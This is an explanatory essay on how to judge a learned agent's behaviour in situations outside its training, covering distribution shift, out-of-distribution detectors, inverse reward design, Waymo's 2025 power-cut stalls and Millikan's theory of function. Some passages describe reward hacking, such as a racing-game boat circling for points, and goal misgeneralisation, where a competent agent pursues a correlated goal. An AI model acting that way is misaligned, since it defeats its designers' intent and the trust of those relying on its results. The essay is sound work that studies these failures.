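# Evaluating a learned agent's behaviour in situations outside its training distribution

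## What does it mean for a situation to lie outside an agent's training?

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions over time and learned how to choose them through training, not from rules written by a programmer. Examples are programs that play video games, networks that steer cars or robot arms, and language models that operate software. Training covers a finite set of situations, and people then use the agent in others. Machine-learning researchers try to measure and predict what it will do there. Whether that behaviour counts as good, bad or faulty is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers of biology have long studied a similar question about what makes a heart or an instinct count as working properly, and whether it can do so in surroundings that the organism's ancestors never encountered.

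An agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does. A driving agent's policy, for example, takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, the environment returns a number called the reward after each action, and the rewards over a whole episode (such as one game or one journey) add up to the return. Training gradually adjusts the policy's numerical settings to raise the average return. Other methods adjust them to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error, such as the difference between the agent's steering angle and the one a human driver chose at the same spot. In both cases, the training objective is a formula that someone chose, and it may not capture what the designers wanted.

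Developers check whether training worked by testing the agent on cases they held back. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual assumption behind such tests, which is that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution, meaning the same pool of possible situations with the same frequencies. This is abbreviated to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

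The assumption provides a statistical guarantee. Suppose a driving agent completes 900 of 1,000 held-back journeys. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the success rate measured on n cases differs from the true rate by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For 1,000 journeys and a margin of five percentage points, this is less than 1.4%, so the true rate is very probably close to 90%. But the guarantee applies only to the average over the pool, not to any single case. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 journeys, a test of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of not including it, and the agent's behaviour in it barely affects the average anyway. The guarantee also no longer holds once the pool changes.

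A situation can be new to the agent without being out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, Procgen is a suite of video games in which a program generates each level from a seed number. In the standard protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. Almost all of these are new to the agent, but the test stays within the distribution because the 200 training levels were a random sample from the same range. A situation is OOD if it never or almost never occurs in the training distribution, under some stated description of situations. Whether a situation counts as OOD therefore depends heavily on the description used.

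### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. Four kinds matter here.

- New observations: a car that learned to drive in daylight goes out at dusk.
- New dynamics: the same car brakes on ice and slides.
- A new relation between features and reward: a sorting robot learned where red labels marked parcels to ship, and now works in a depot where red labels mark parcels to hold.
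- States that the agent's own actions lead it into: a car that learned by copying careful drivers drifts onto the verge, where no careful driver ever took it.

A finer scheme comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the probability of one step of interaction as a product:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

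Here s is the state of the world, o the observation it produces, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. In this scheme, a shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. The scheme splits "new observations" in two, since a strange image can come from a strange scene or from an ordinary scene viewed through a different lens. It also includes changes in the hardware or number format used to run the policy, which the list above does not cover.

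The distinctions have practical weight, because an agent that copes with one change may collapse under another. Wibowo and colleagues collect results from earlier benchmarks to show it. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, agents from a training method named PIE-G still succeeded 60% of the time under drastic changes of colour, but only 16% of the time under drastic changes of camera view. For a rival method, SGQN, the figures were 32% and 51%. Asking which of the two is "more robust" has no answer until someone names the change. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a policy that earned 5,751 in its normal conditions earned 901 when the testers added random noise to its observations, and 3,790 when they added noise of the same standard deviation to its actions. (Equal standard deviations need not be equally severe disturbances, so the comparison does not prove that sensing matters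 more than movement.)

The change in the parcel example has two possible explanations. The reward rule may have changed, so that the same act in the same state now earns a different reward. Or the rule may always have been "ship what the customer ordered", and red labels were merely correlated with it in the first depot. In that case, only the mix of states has changed. The robot's behaviour may look identical either way. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a competent agent learns to follow the correlated feature and so pursues a goal other than the intended one.

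An agent's own actions can take it outside its training distribution even if the world has not changed. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider an agent that copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. One error can take the agent into a state the expert never visited, where its training doesn't help, and it may then err at every remaining step. Over T steps there are T chances of a first error, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, so the bound on the expected number of extra mistakes is T²ε rather than Tε. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is 10 mistakes rather than 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, but on some problems the number of mistakes does grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues propose letting the agent act, asking the expert what it should have done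 in the states it reached, adding the answers to the training data and training again. The number of extra mistakes then grows roughly linearly with T, provided the expert can recover from the agent's errors within a few steps.

Language models show something similar. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to make errors when the text it is working from contains its past errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved performance on long tasks, though this works only where the earlier turns are not needed. Wibowo and colleagues would not call such cases "distributional shift", because no mechanism of the interaction has changed and the unfamiliar states are only a consequence of the policy. That rule is sensible when looking for causes, but why the car is on the verge makes little difference to someone asking how the agent will behave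 there.

### New under which description?

A situation can differ from everything in an agent's training data and still lie within its training distribution. Almost every image from a car's camera has a new combination of pixel values, yet most show familiar kinds of street scene. A driving agent that treated every new image as unprecedented would never drive.

A natural repair is to define "inside" geometrically, but this puts practically every test image outside, including those on which networks do very well. The definition treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and counts a new image as inside if it falls within the convex hull of the training images, the smallest convex region that contains them all. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows why so few images qualify. For points spread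 evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of samples needed before a new one is likely to fall inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d. That is about eleven trillion at 100 dimensions, and the photographs in the paper's ImageNet experiments have 150,528 dimensions.

The same paper shows more clearly that the answer depends on how the situation is described. The experimenters took a network's internal summary of each ImageNet picture, picked some of its features at random, and measured how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With the same test and training pictures each time, the share was 90% for 10 features, 26% for 20, and 1% for 30. Measuring distance from the hull gives yet another answer. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that test images lie outside the hull but much nearer to it than random data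 does.

Defining a strange situation as one that was improbable in training may work better than a geometric definition. However, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that for continuous data, even perfect knowledge of the training distribution would not settle which situations are strange. Methods that use this definition compare probability densities, which depend on how the data are encoded. For example, if a quantity x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, the density at 0.9 is nine times the density at 0.1, so 0.1 looks stranger. Recording x² instead of x loses no information, since taking the square root recovers x, but the density becomes 1 everywhere and no value looks stranger than any other. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable re-encoding can give the points almost any ranking by density.

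The probability of a set of situations does not depend on how they are encoded. Street scenes with a horse on the road, for example, make up the same fraction of the training data however the images are stored. But someone has to choose the set, because there are infinitely many ways to mark off the rarest 5% of a distribution and the data do not determine which to use. Researchers also make different choices in practice. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some count an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if it belongs to an entirely new class, while others include changes of style or context.

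A description can also make a changed situation look familiar. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its position correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and sees the scene through a camera that mirrors it. In both periods the agent observes "left" 70% of the time, so the change becomes apparent only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

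### The autoencoder as a yardstick

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It is trained to minimise the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error. Because it is trained only on the training data, it may rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, in which case the reconstruction error could serve as a measure of distance from the training data.

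A contributor to the online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* proposes a safety device on this principle. In the example, a factory robot chases a dropped part and opens the emergency exit. Daylight, sky and buildings do not compress into anything like a factory scene, so the error jumps and a simpler controller stops the robot. Another participant responds with a case the detector would miss. Someone installs a new machine with AI features in the factory, and the robot has never trained alongside another AI. This may greatly affect what the robot does next, but the new machine looks like any other machine, so it compresses well and the detector does not trigger.

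Experiments support the worry, though for simpler reasons than the objector gave. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, begin with training points that all lie on a diagonal line. The autoencoder learns to store each point's position along the line, which is enough to rebuild the point exactly. It can therefore also rebuild a point a million times further out on the same line. They then trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, searched its compressed space, and found a shape that resembles none of those digits. The shape's reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Whether the fault appeared depended on the random starting point of training and the choice of digits, so a detector that relies on reconstruction error may pass every check its builders make and still have this fault.

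A less constrained autoencoder can fail by learning to copy its input. In *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021), networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles reconstructed photographs of house numbers just as accurately, and the experimenters could not get them to distinguish the two. Other kinds of detector have a related problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect dogs. The detector ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The classifier had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats because its training task did not require them. Such detectors measure novelty using the features learned in training, which may omit the one that makes a situation dangerous.

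### Scoring badly, acting badly and being defective

When an agent does something unwelcome in an unfamiliar situation, people say it failed. "Failed" can mean that the agent scored badly, acted badly, or is defective, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Scores need careful interpretation. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is average performance on training situations minus average performance on test situations. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that picks its actions at random will probably have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly in both. A test may also be harder than the training was, in which case a fall in the score partly reflects the test's difficulty.

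The measure used to evaluate an agent may not track whether it behaved well. A car that stops for a child in the road scores worse on journey time than one that does not. The discussion about the factory robot contains the opposite case, where skill survives but good conduct does not. Its example is a soldier who defects to another army with his fighting skills intact. The discussion opens with the conjecture that this cannot happen to a trained agent, because an agent too far from its training to behave as intended would also be too far from it to behave intelligently. Bad conduct in strange situations would then at least be clumsy. Several replies reject the conjecture, and the best reason they offer is that competence and good conduct may depend on different regularities in the training data. Those behind good conduct may stop holding sooner.

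A defect is a fault in the agent itself. The HalfCheetah policy whose score fell from 5,751 to 901 had not changed; the noise was in the input it received. By contrast, if developers round off the numbers in a policy so that it runs on a cheaper chip, and it then picks different actions from the same observations, the agent itself has changed. Comparing it with the original would reveal the change without any unfamiliar situation. In most of the troubling cases, the policy is exactly as training left it, so calling it defective requires some account of what it is supposed to do beyond what it was rewarded for. One candidate is its etiological function, meaning the past effect that explains why items of its type exist or persist, but past effects occurred in past situations, which did not include the one in dispute.

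## By what standard can behaviour in an unprecedented situation be judged?

Judging an agent's behaviour requires comparing what it did with what it should have done. This is usually easy in a familiar situation, because a test score, an instruction or an expert's example already provides a standard. When nobody foresaw the situation, several standards could apply, and they can conflict.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a simple case. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot that reaches a target quickly and keeps off the grass where it can. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for those. Once in use, the robot comes across lava. People could judge its next move by any of five standards:

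- The training objective: the robot does well if its reward formula, applied to the lava, gives a high number.
- The intended goal: it does well if it does what Alice wanted, which surely included not melting.
- The declared purpose or operating limits: if Alice sold the robot for use in gardens only, whoever took it to a volcano is at fault.
- The interests of those affected: it does well if its owner and any bystanders come out of it well, whatever Alice wrote or wanted.
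- The agent's own goal: if training left the robot pursuing some goal, it does well when it achieves that one, even if Alice would be appalled.

Etiological function would be a sixth standard, and needs separate treatment.

### Where the training objective gives out

The training objective looks like the obvious choice, because someone has written it down. But the phrase covers both a formula for scoring single steps and the average score that training raises. Leaving aside the way an agent's actions affect which states it meets, the average is

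J(π) = Σ p(s) · r(s, π(s))

where p(s) is how often state s comes up in training, π(s) is what policy π does there, and r is the reward. If a state never comes up, p(s) is zero and its term vanishes. A policy that drives round lava and one that drives into it can therefore have exactly the same average, and the average gives no reason to prefer either.

Applying the formula directly to the new state does not always help. If an agent learns by copying an expert, its loss cannot be computed in a state the expert never visited. Ross and colleagues' remedy supplies the missing expert action, but only afterwards. In Alice's case the formula produces an arbitrary number, because her reward depends on a classifier that has learned only the terrain types she expected. The classifier gives lava one of those labels, and the reward is based on that label.

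The score on the training objective can also be clear and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an example of reward hacking, in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. By the training objective the boat did very well. Hardly anyone says it did, so people must already be judging it by something else, most plausibly by what the designer wanted.

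### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, given the environment she had in mind. They call inferring the true reward from the written one "inverse reward design". They assume that the more a designer truly values the behaviour a reward leads to in the training environment, the more likely she is to write that reward, but they assume nothing about the behaviour it leads to in other environments.

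The inference has five steps.

1. Describe each journey by a list of counts, φ, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares it crosses. The reward for a journey is the weighted sum w·φ. Alice's written weights are w̃, and the weights that express what she really wants are w*.
2. Work out how a robot following w̃ would travel in the training environment, and average the counts over its journeys. Call the result φ̃.
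3. Assume that the probability of Alice writing w̃, given her true weights, is proportional to exp(β w*·φ̃). The number β expresses how skilled she is. If it is large, she nearly always writes a reward that works well in training. If it is zero, she writes one at random.
4. Use Bayes' rule to find how probable each candidate w is, given what she wrote:

   P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before seeing the reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the rewards Alice could have written, so a candidate gains nothing by rating every possible behaviour highly. No journey in training crosses lava, so the weight on lava multiplies zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights were independent, Alice's reward therefore leaves its belief about the lava weight unchanged.

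Suppose the robot must choose between a short route across four dirt squares and one lava square and a detour across eight dirt squares, and each dirt square loses it one point. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally scores the short route at −4 and the detour at −8, and drives through the lava. If the robot instead considers lava weights of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely, they average zero, so maximising expected reward still takes it through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −24 for the short route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

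"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they observed each square only as 50 raw numbers, none of which marked lava. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for some squares, one indicating grass and the other the target. The reward gave no evidence about which sensor mattered, so the robot went to a target that both sensors indicated. The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier's labels, which sometimes identified lava as the target.

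Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also needs the candidate rewards to include the true one, or something close to it. If the robot perceived terrain as colour values and the reward had to be a weighted sum of these, there might be no weights that express what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as evidence about the true one. This should help with anything that appears in at least one of the environments, but if lava appeared in none, the robot would still have no evidence about it.

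Planning for the worst case also needs a baseline, because shifting all the counts by a constant can change which route the robot chooses. One baseline that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider gives the robot's starting point a value of zero. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is, which is sensible only if staying there does no harm.

Inverse reward design shows that the written reward can't be used to judge what the robot does about lava, which leaves Alice's wishes as the standard. For lava this is enough, because anyone can guess what she would say.

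### When the usual marks of a concept come apart

Sometimes the designer's own concepts stop fitting the situation. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this "model splintering". He works on a remedy called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general context.

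In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong describes an agent that earns reward for images of happy people. In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the face and the word predict reward equally well. Later the agent becomes able to change the text and can produce a gloomy face labelled "happy". The training data do not determine whether that image deserves a reward. Armstrong wants the agent to notice that the face and the word no longer match and to generate several candidate meanings for its reward, which people could choose between.

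Listing the candidate extensions is hard. Armstrong describes a task in which each image contains two handwritten digits, one above the other, and in training both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each zero is also a feature that is enough to tell the two kinds of image apart, so there are hundreds of possible extensions. Armstrong proposes looking at unlabelled images from the new situation. If many show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If the digits split down the middle, a different distinction is useful. This seems right when the agent has plenty of new data, but a situation that arises for the first time may provide only one example.

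A concept can also have more than one successor. Armstrong points out that the everyday notion of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. Someone who asked for "a warm room" before the two were distinguished had not chosen between them.

The case for optimism is that people extend concepts all the time, often tolerably well. Armstrong cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He also argues that some wrong extensions may be easy to exclude. An agent trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to make more such videos, which fits the data perfectly. But a goal concerning the people in the videos fits far better than one about stock prices, so if the first goal is ruled out, the next candidate may be close to what the designers meant. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but has not proved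 it. He also says that no theory shows concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and that his own formalism is general enough to produce toy examples of both.

The suffrage example has a weakness as evidence, since people today call that extension a success because they accept the value it led to, while many of those who first endorsed the phrase would have called it a mistake. So "the intended goal, properly extended" may mean what the designers would have said at the time, or what they or their successors would say after reflection, and these can differ.

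Sometimes the people judging an agent's behaviour have no settled view of it. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that provides its shareholders with an odd kind of value, partly by manipulation but without breaking the law. The story involves living teddies grown from human brain tissue. Armstrong says he could approve or disapprove of the executive's conduct, and would want to know more about whether the teddies can suffer. More facts might settle the matter. If they did not, the intended goal would not be enough to judge the conduct, and people would have to decide what to want.

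### Declared purposes and operating limits

A public declaration of a system's purpose avoids some of this guesswork. The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Courts and regulators are to look for it in materials the provider supplies, such as instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider can't escape responsibility by declaring a narrow purpose.

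The counterpart for automated vehicles is the operational design domain, a term from the engineering standard SAE J3016 for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, such as road types, areas, weather and times of day. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described its own domain in a statement to California's regulator in August. The domain covers every type of road its services can reach, all speed limits, rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up over a wide area.

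Limits like these can apply to a case that nobody imagined, because they use general terms. A car that meets a runaway circus elephant on a rainy street is still within its domain, so its maker has undertaken that it can cope. A frozen street is outside the domain, so there the car would be at fault for driving at all. But the domain only establishes whether the car may drive, and judging how well it drives around an elephant requires another standard.

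Declared purposes have a further weakness, which is that the people who declare them may have others. Fumagalli, Ferrario and Guizzardi (2024), in *A Teleological Approach to Information Systems Design*, argue that an information system should answer to the explicitly declared purposes of its creators and also to those of its users. One of their examples is a search engine that shows ratings and images. These may help people find things, and probably also keep them on the page for longer. By one purpose a user who lingers is a success, and by the other possibly a failure. (Whether purposes like these give a trained network a function is a question for later.)

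### Three senses of "good"

Some disagreements about an agent's behaviour are about what "good" means. A knife is good of its kind if it cuts well, even if a murderer is using it. To judge whether an agent is good in this sense, one needs to know what kind of thing it is and what such things are for. The training objective, the intended goal and the declared purpose are competing answers to what the agent is for.

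Water is good for a plant in a different sense, because the plant fares better with it. Something can be good for a learned agent in this sense only if the agent has a welfare. Its reward does not show that it has one, because reward is only a training signal. Achieving a goal does not guarantee faring well either, since people often get what they were after and are worse off.

Whether behaviour is morally good depends on how it treats everyone it affects, so a moral standard must account for their interests. Many philosophers hold that only a being that can understand moral reasons can deserve blame. If they are right, a robot that lacks this ability and crushes a child's foot has caused a bad outcome but done no moral wrong, and any blame belongs to people who built, sold or deployed it.

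### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

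Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which vehicles halt and take turns. A car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and then waits for the answer. In a filing to the state regulator the following month, Waymo (2026) reported that signals began to fail at about noon and that the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars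 successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing shows that this must be the number of stops. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026.

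Learned components do much of the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a large trained model in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar readings and another, a vision-language model, interprets complex scenes. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists driving actions and predictions about other road users among the model's outputs. But Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes the four-way-stop rule as programmed by Waymo. The filing does not make clear whether a learned estimate of confidence or a written rule triggered the requests for help. Those requests queued for human staff, and Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants.

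Whether the power cut was unfamiliar therefore depends on how it is described. The cars could handle a dark signal, and Waymo says that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but the number of dark signals at once was new. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, sixty cars are waiting after half an hour, even though each has behaved exactly as it would with one broken light.

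It is hard to establish how well the cars did by their training objective, because Waymo uses reinforcement learning but has not made its reward formula public. If the formula scores each car separately, it leaves out the delay a car causes others by joining the queue. A waiting car might then score well while the street behind it filled up.

Judged against Waymo's intentions, the cars behaved as designed but produced a result the company did not want. Waymo wrote after the outage that it develops its system for the world as it is, "including when infrastructure fails". Cars stuck at junctions did not meet that aim, and at the March hearing the company apologised for the disruption. But its engineers had intended uncertain cars to wait so that they would not enter a junction wrongly. In keeping with this reading, Waymo's remedies are an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals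 and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often.

Waymo could not plausibly claim that the streets were outside the declared limits. *Resolution TL-19144*, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), describes an earlier version of the domain for San Francisco, which allowed driving at any time of day or night, on roads with limits up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and fog. Waymo also says that it designed the cars to handle dark traffic signals. However, the required declarations cover risks to some people more fully than risks to others. CPUC (2026) requires operators to file a plan for minimising risk to their passengers, who did not include the patient waiting for the ambulance.

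The interests of those affected count heavily against the stops that blocked emergency crews, but it doesn't follow that every car should have driven on, because entering a dark junction wrongly can kill someone. Waymo told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. If correct, that is a strong argument for having them in the city, but the figure is an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence about one evening without traffic lights. The evening also shows a problem with treating "stay where you are" as the safe default, as one version of inverse reward design does, because a stationary car is harmless in a car park but not in front of a fire engine.

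The moral question is then what people at Waymo could have foreseen. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which San Francisco has had before. Sometimes an operator should have planned for a combination of events that was absent from the car's training, by having more staff or deciding earlier to clear the streets.

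Nothing in the published record suggests that waiting left a car better or worse off by the standard of its own goal. If its goal was something like "never enter a junction without confirmation", it achieved that goal. But a car that aimed to get its passenger home safely, and had learned that asking first was the way to do so, would also have waited at the junction with its lights blinking.

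## Can a history of selection set a standard for a case that never occurred in it?

Etiological function is the sixth standard for judging what an agent does in a strange situation. It began in the philosophy of biology as an attempt to explain what people mean when they say that hearts are for pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping sound that doctors find useful, but nobody thinks that hearts are for thumping. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a way to explain the difference without a designer. He suggested that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z happens as a result of X being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and would still have them if hearts were silent. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the work of the next twenty years as refinement of Wright's idea.

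A heart had to exist before it could pump, so its own pumping cannot explain why it exists. Later versions therefore look to its ancestors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Karen Neander's 1991 definition for physiology, on which an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the animal's ancestors (their success at passing on genes, including through relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Some philosophers count only recent selection. The forelimbs of a penguin's distant ancestors spread because they were good for flying, but a penguin that cannot fly has nothing wrong with its flippers.

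Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a broader definition, which also covers learned behaviour, words and tools. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and exists partly because they performed it. An item also has a function if something that already had that function produced the item as its means of performing it.

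On this theory an item can fail at its function, because its function depends on what its ancestors did. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, just as a can opener that doesn't work is still for opening cans. Robert Cummins's rival theory defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. A part that cannot make the contribution does not have the function, so it cannot fail at it. On Cummins's theory, clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle. Millikan accepts that they function as rain-makers there, but she points out that they have no purpose.

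Her definition of "function" is meant to describe what a function is, as "water is H2O" describes what water is, rather than what people have in mind when they use the word. William Harvey worked out what the heart was for in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water without knowing its chemistry. She accepts the definition's odd results, such as that an exact copy of a person that came together by chance would have a heart with no function.

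The standard is also purely descriptive. When we say that a heart is failing at its function, we compare it with the hearts that explain why it exists, and it doesn't follow that anybody ought to do anything about it. But the comparison seems to need a precedent. If an animal meets a situation that none of its ancestors met, none of them did anything there that could help explain why the animal exists.

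### Plus and quus

A puzzle about arithmetic shows how serious this difficulty is. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57. A teacher asks her for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. But there is another operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

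Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as addition. If she meant quus all along, the right answer was 5. Any finite list of sums fits infinitely many operations that give different answers for sums not on the list. Similarly, the training average for Alice's robot did not determine how it should treat lava.

An instruction she once gave herself, such as "count on from the first number", doesn't settle which operation she means, because her past counting is also a finite record and fits many ways of carrying out the instruction. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle it either. People are disposed to make mistakes, especially with long columns of figures, and some numbers are too large for any human brain to handle. More importantly, a disposition is a fact about what she would answer, not what she should. Kripke concludes that there is no fact about which operation she means,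 and he attributes this conclusion to Wittgenstein.

### The hoverfly's turn

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that there is a fact about what someone means, and that it lies partly in the past. She says that to mean addition is to have a purpose, and that an answer is wrong if it does not accord with that purpose. A creature must have some purposes that it never puts into words or any other inner code, because interpreting words or code one way rather than another already takes a purpose. Millikan takes these basic purposes to be biological functions, and her first example is the hoverfly.

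A male hoverfly hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. Millikan draws the details from the biologists Collett and Land. The female is about 0.7 metres away when he first sees her, and she cruises at about 8 metres a second. He accelerates at a steady 30 to 35 metres per second per second, in a straight line towards where she is going to be. Because these quantities hardly vary, he can aim using only two features of her image on his retina, which are how far it is from the centre and how fast it is moving:

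turn = angle of image − (angular velocity of image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees a second, the turn is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130. That is a turn of 130 degrees, and the sign gives its direction. (Adding 180 instead of subtracting it gives 230, which leaves him facing the same way.)

The fly almost certainly does not calculate with an inner statement of this rule. He has a mechanism that makes him conform to it, which he inherited because conforming brought his male ancestors to their mates. Millikan concludes that conforming to the rule is one of the fly's biological purposes, even if he has just matured and has never chased anything, or is blind and never will. If a gust of wind happens to turn him to the correct heading, his movement fits the rule, but he has not exercised any competence.

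Something can be a creature's purpose even if the creature rarely achieves it. Very few sperm reach an egg, but reaching one is what their tails are for. A creature can also reliably do things that are not among its purposes. Male hoverflies chase pebbles, distant birds and midges as well as females, so "chase anything of about the right apparent size" describes their behaviour better than "if you see a female, catch it". But only the chases that ended with a female produced descendants, so Millikan counts catching females as the purpose and chasing a bird as a biological accident. She calls the rule about females "distal", because it concerns something out in the world, and the turning rule "proximal", because it concerns the fly's response to what happens on his own retina. The fly follows the distal rule by following the proximal one.

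### A rule with a gap in it

The quus problem also arises for the hoverfly. Suppose that, by chance, no male has ever seen a female whose image crossed his retina in a particular direction at between 500 and 510 degrees a second. (Such speeds are realistic, since a female who crosses his line of sight at right angles, at the distance and speed given above, moves across his view at about 650 degrees a second.) Millikan's "quoverfly" rule prescribes the usual turn at every speed outside this gap, and rest inside it. Both rules fit every successful chase that ever took place, but they differ inside the gap. For an image at 60 degrees moving at 505 degrees a second, the hoverfly rule gives a turn of 170.5 degrees, while under the quoverfly rule he stays where he is.

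Millikan answers that a rule has to explain the successes as well as fit them. In her example, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined. The coat may also be red, but its colour adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, the clause about the gap adds nothing to an explanation of how the ancestors caught females, so it is not part of what the mechanism is for.

The geometry of the chase supports her view. The turning rule worked at 490 and 520 degrees a second because of the distance, the female's speed and the male's acceleration, and the same facts suggest it would have worked at 505.

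Millikan then supposes that the mechanism itself has a blind spot, so that every normal male rests when an image moves at these speeds. The quoverfly rule now describes exactly what hoverflies are disposed to do. She holds that following it is still not their purpose, because resting in the blind spot never helped an ancestor to breed. On her theory, every male falls short of the standard there, so a whole species can share a fault that comparing its living members would not reveal.

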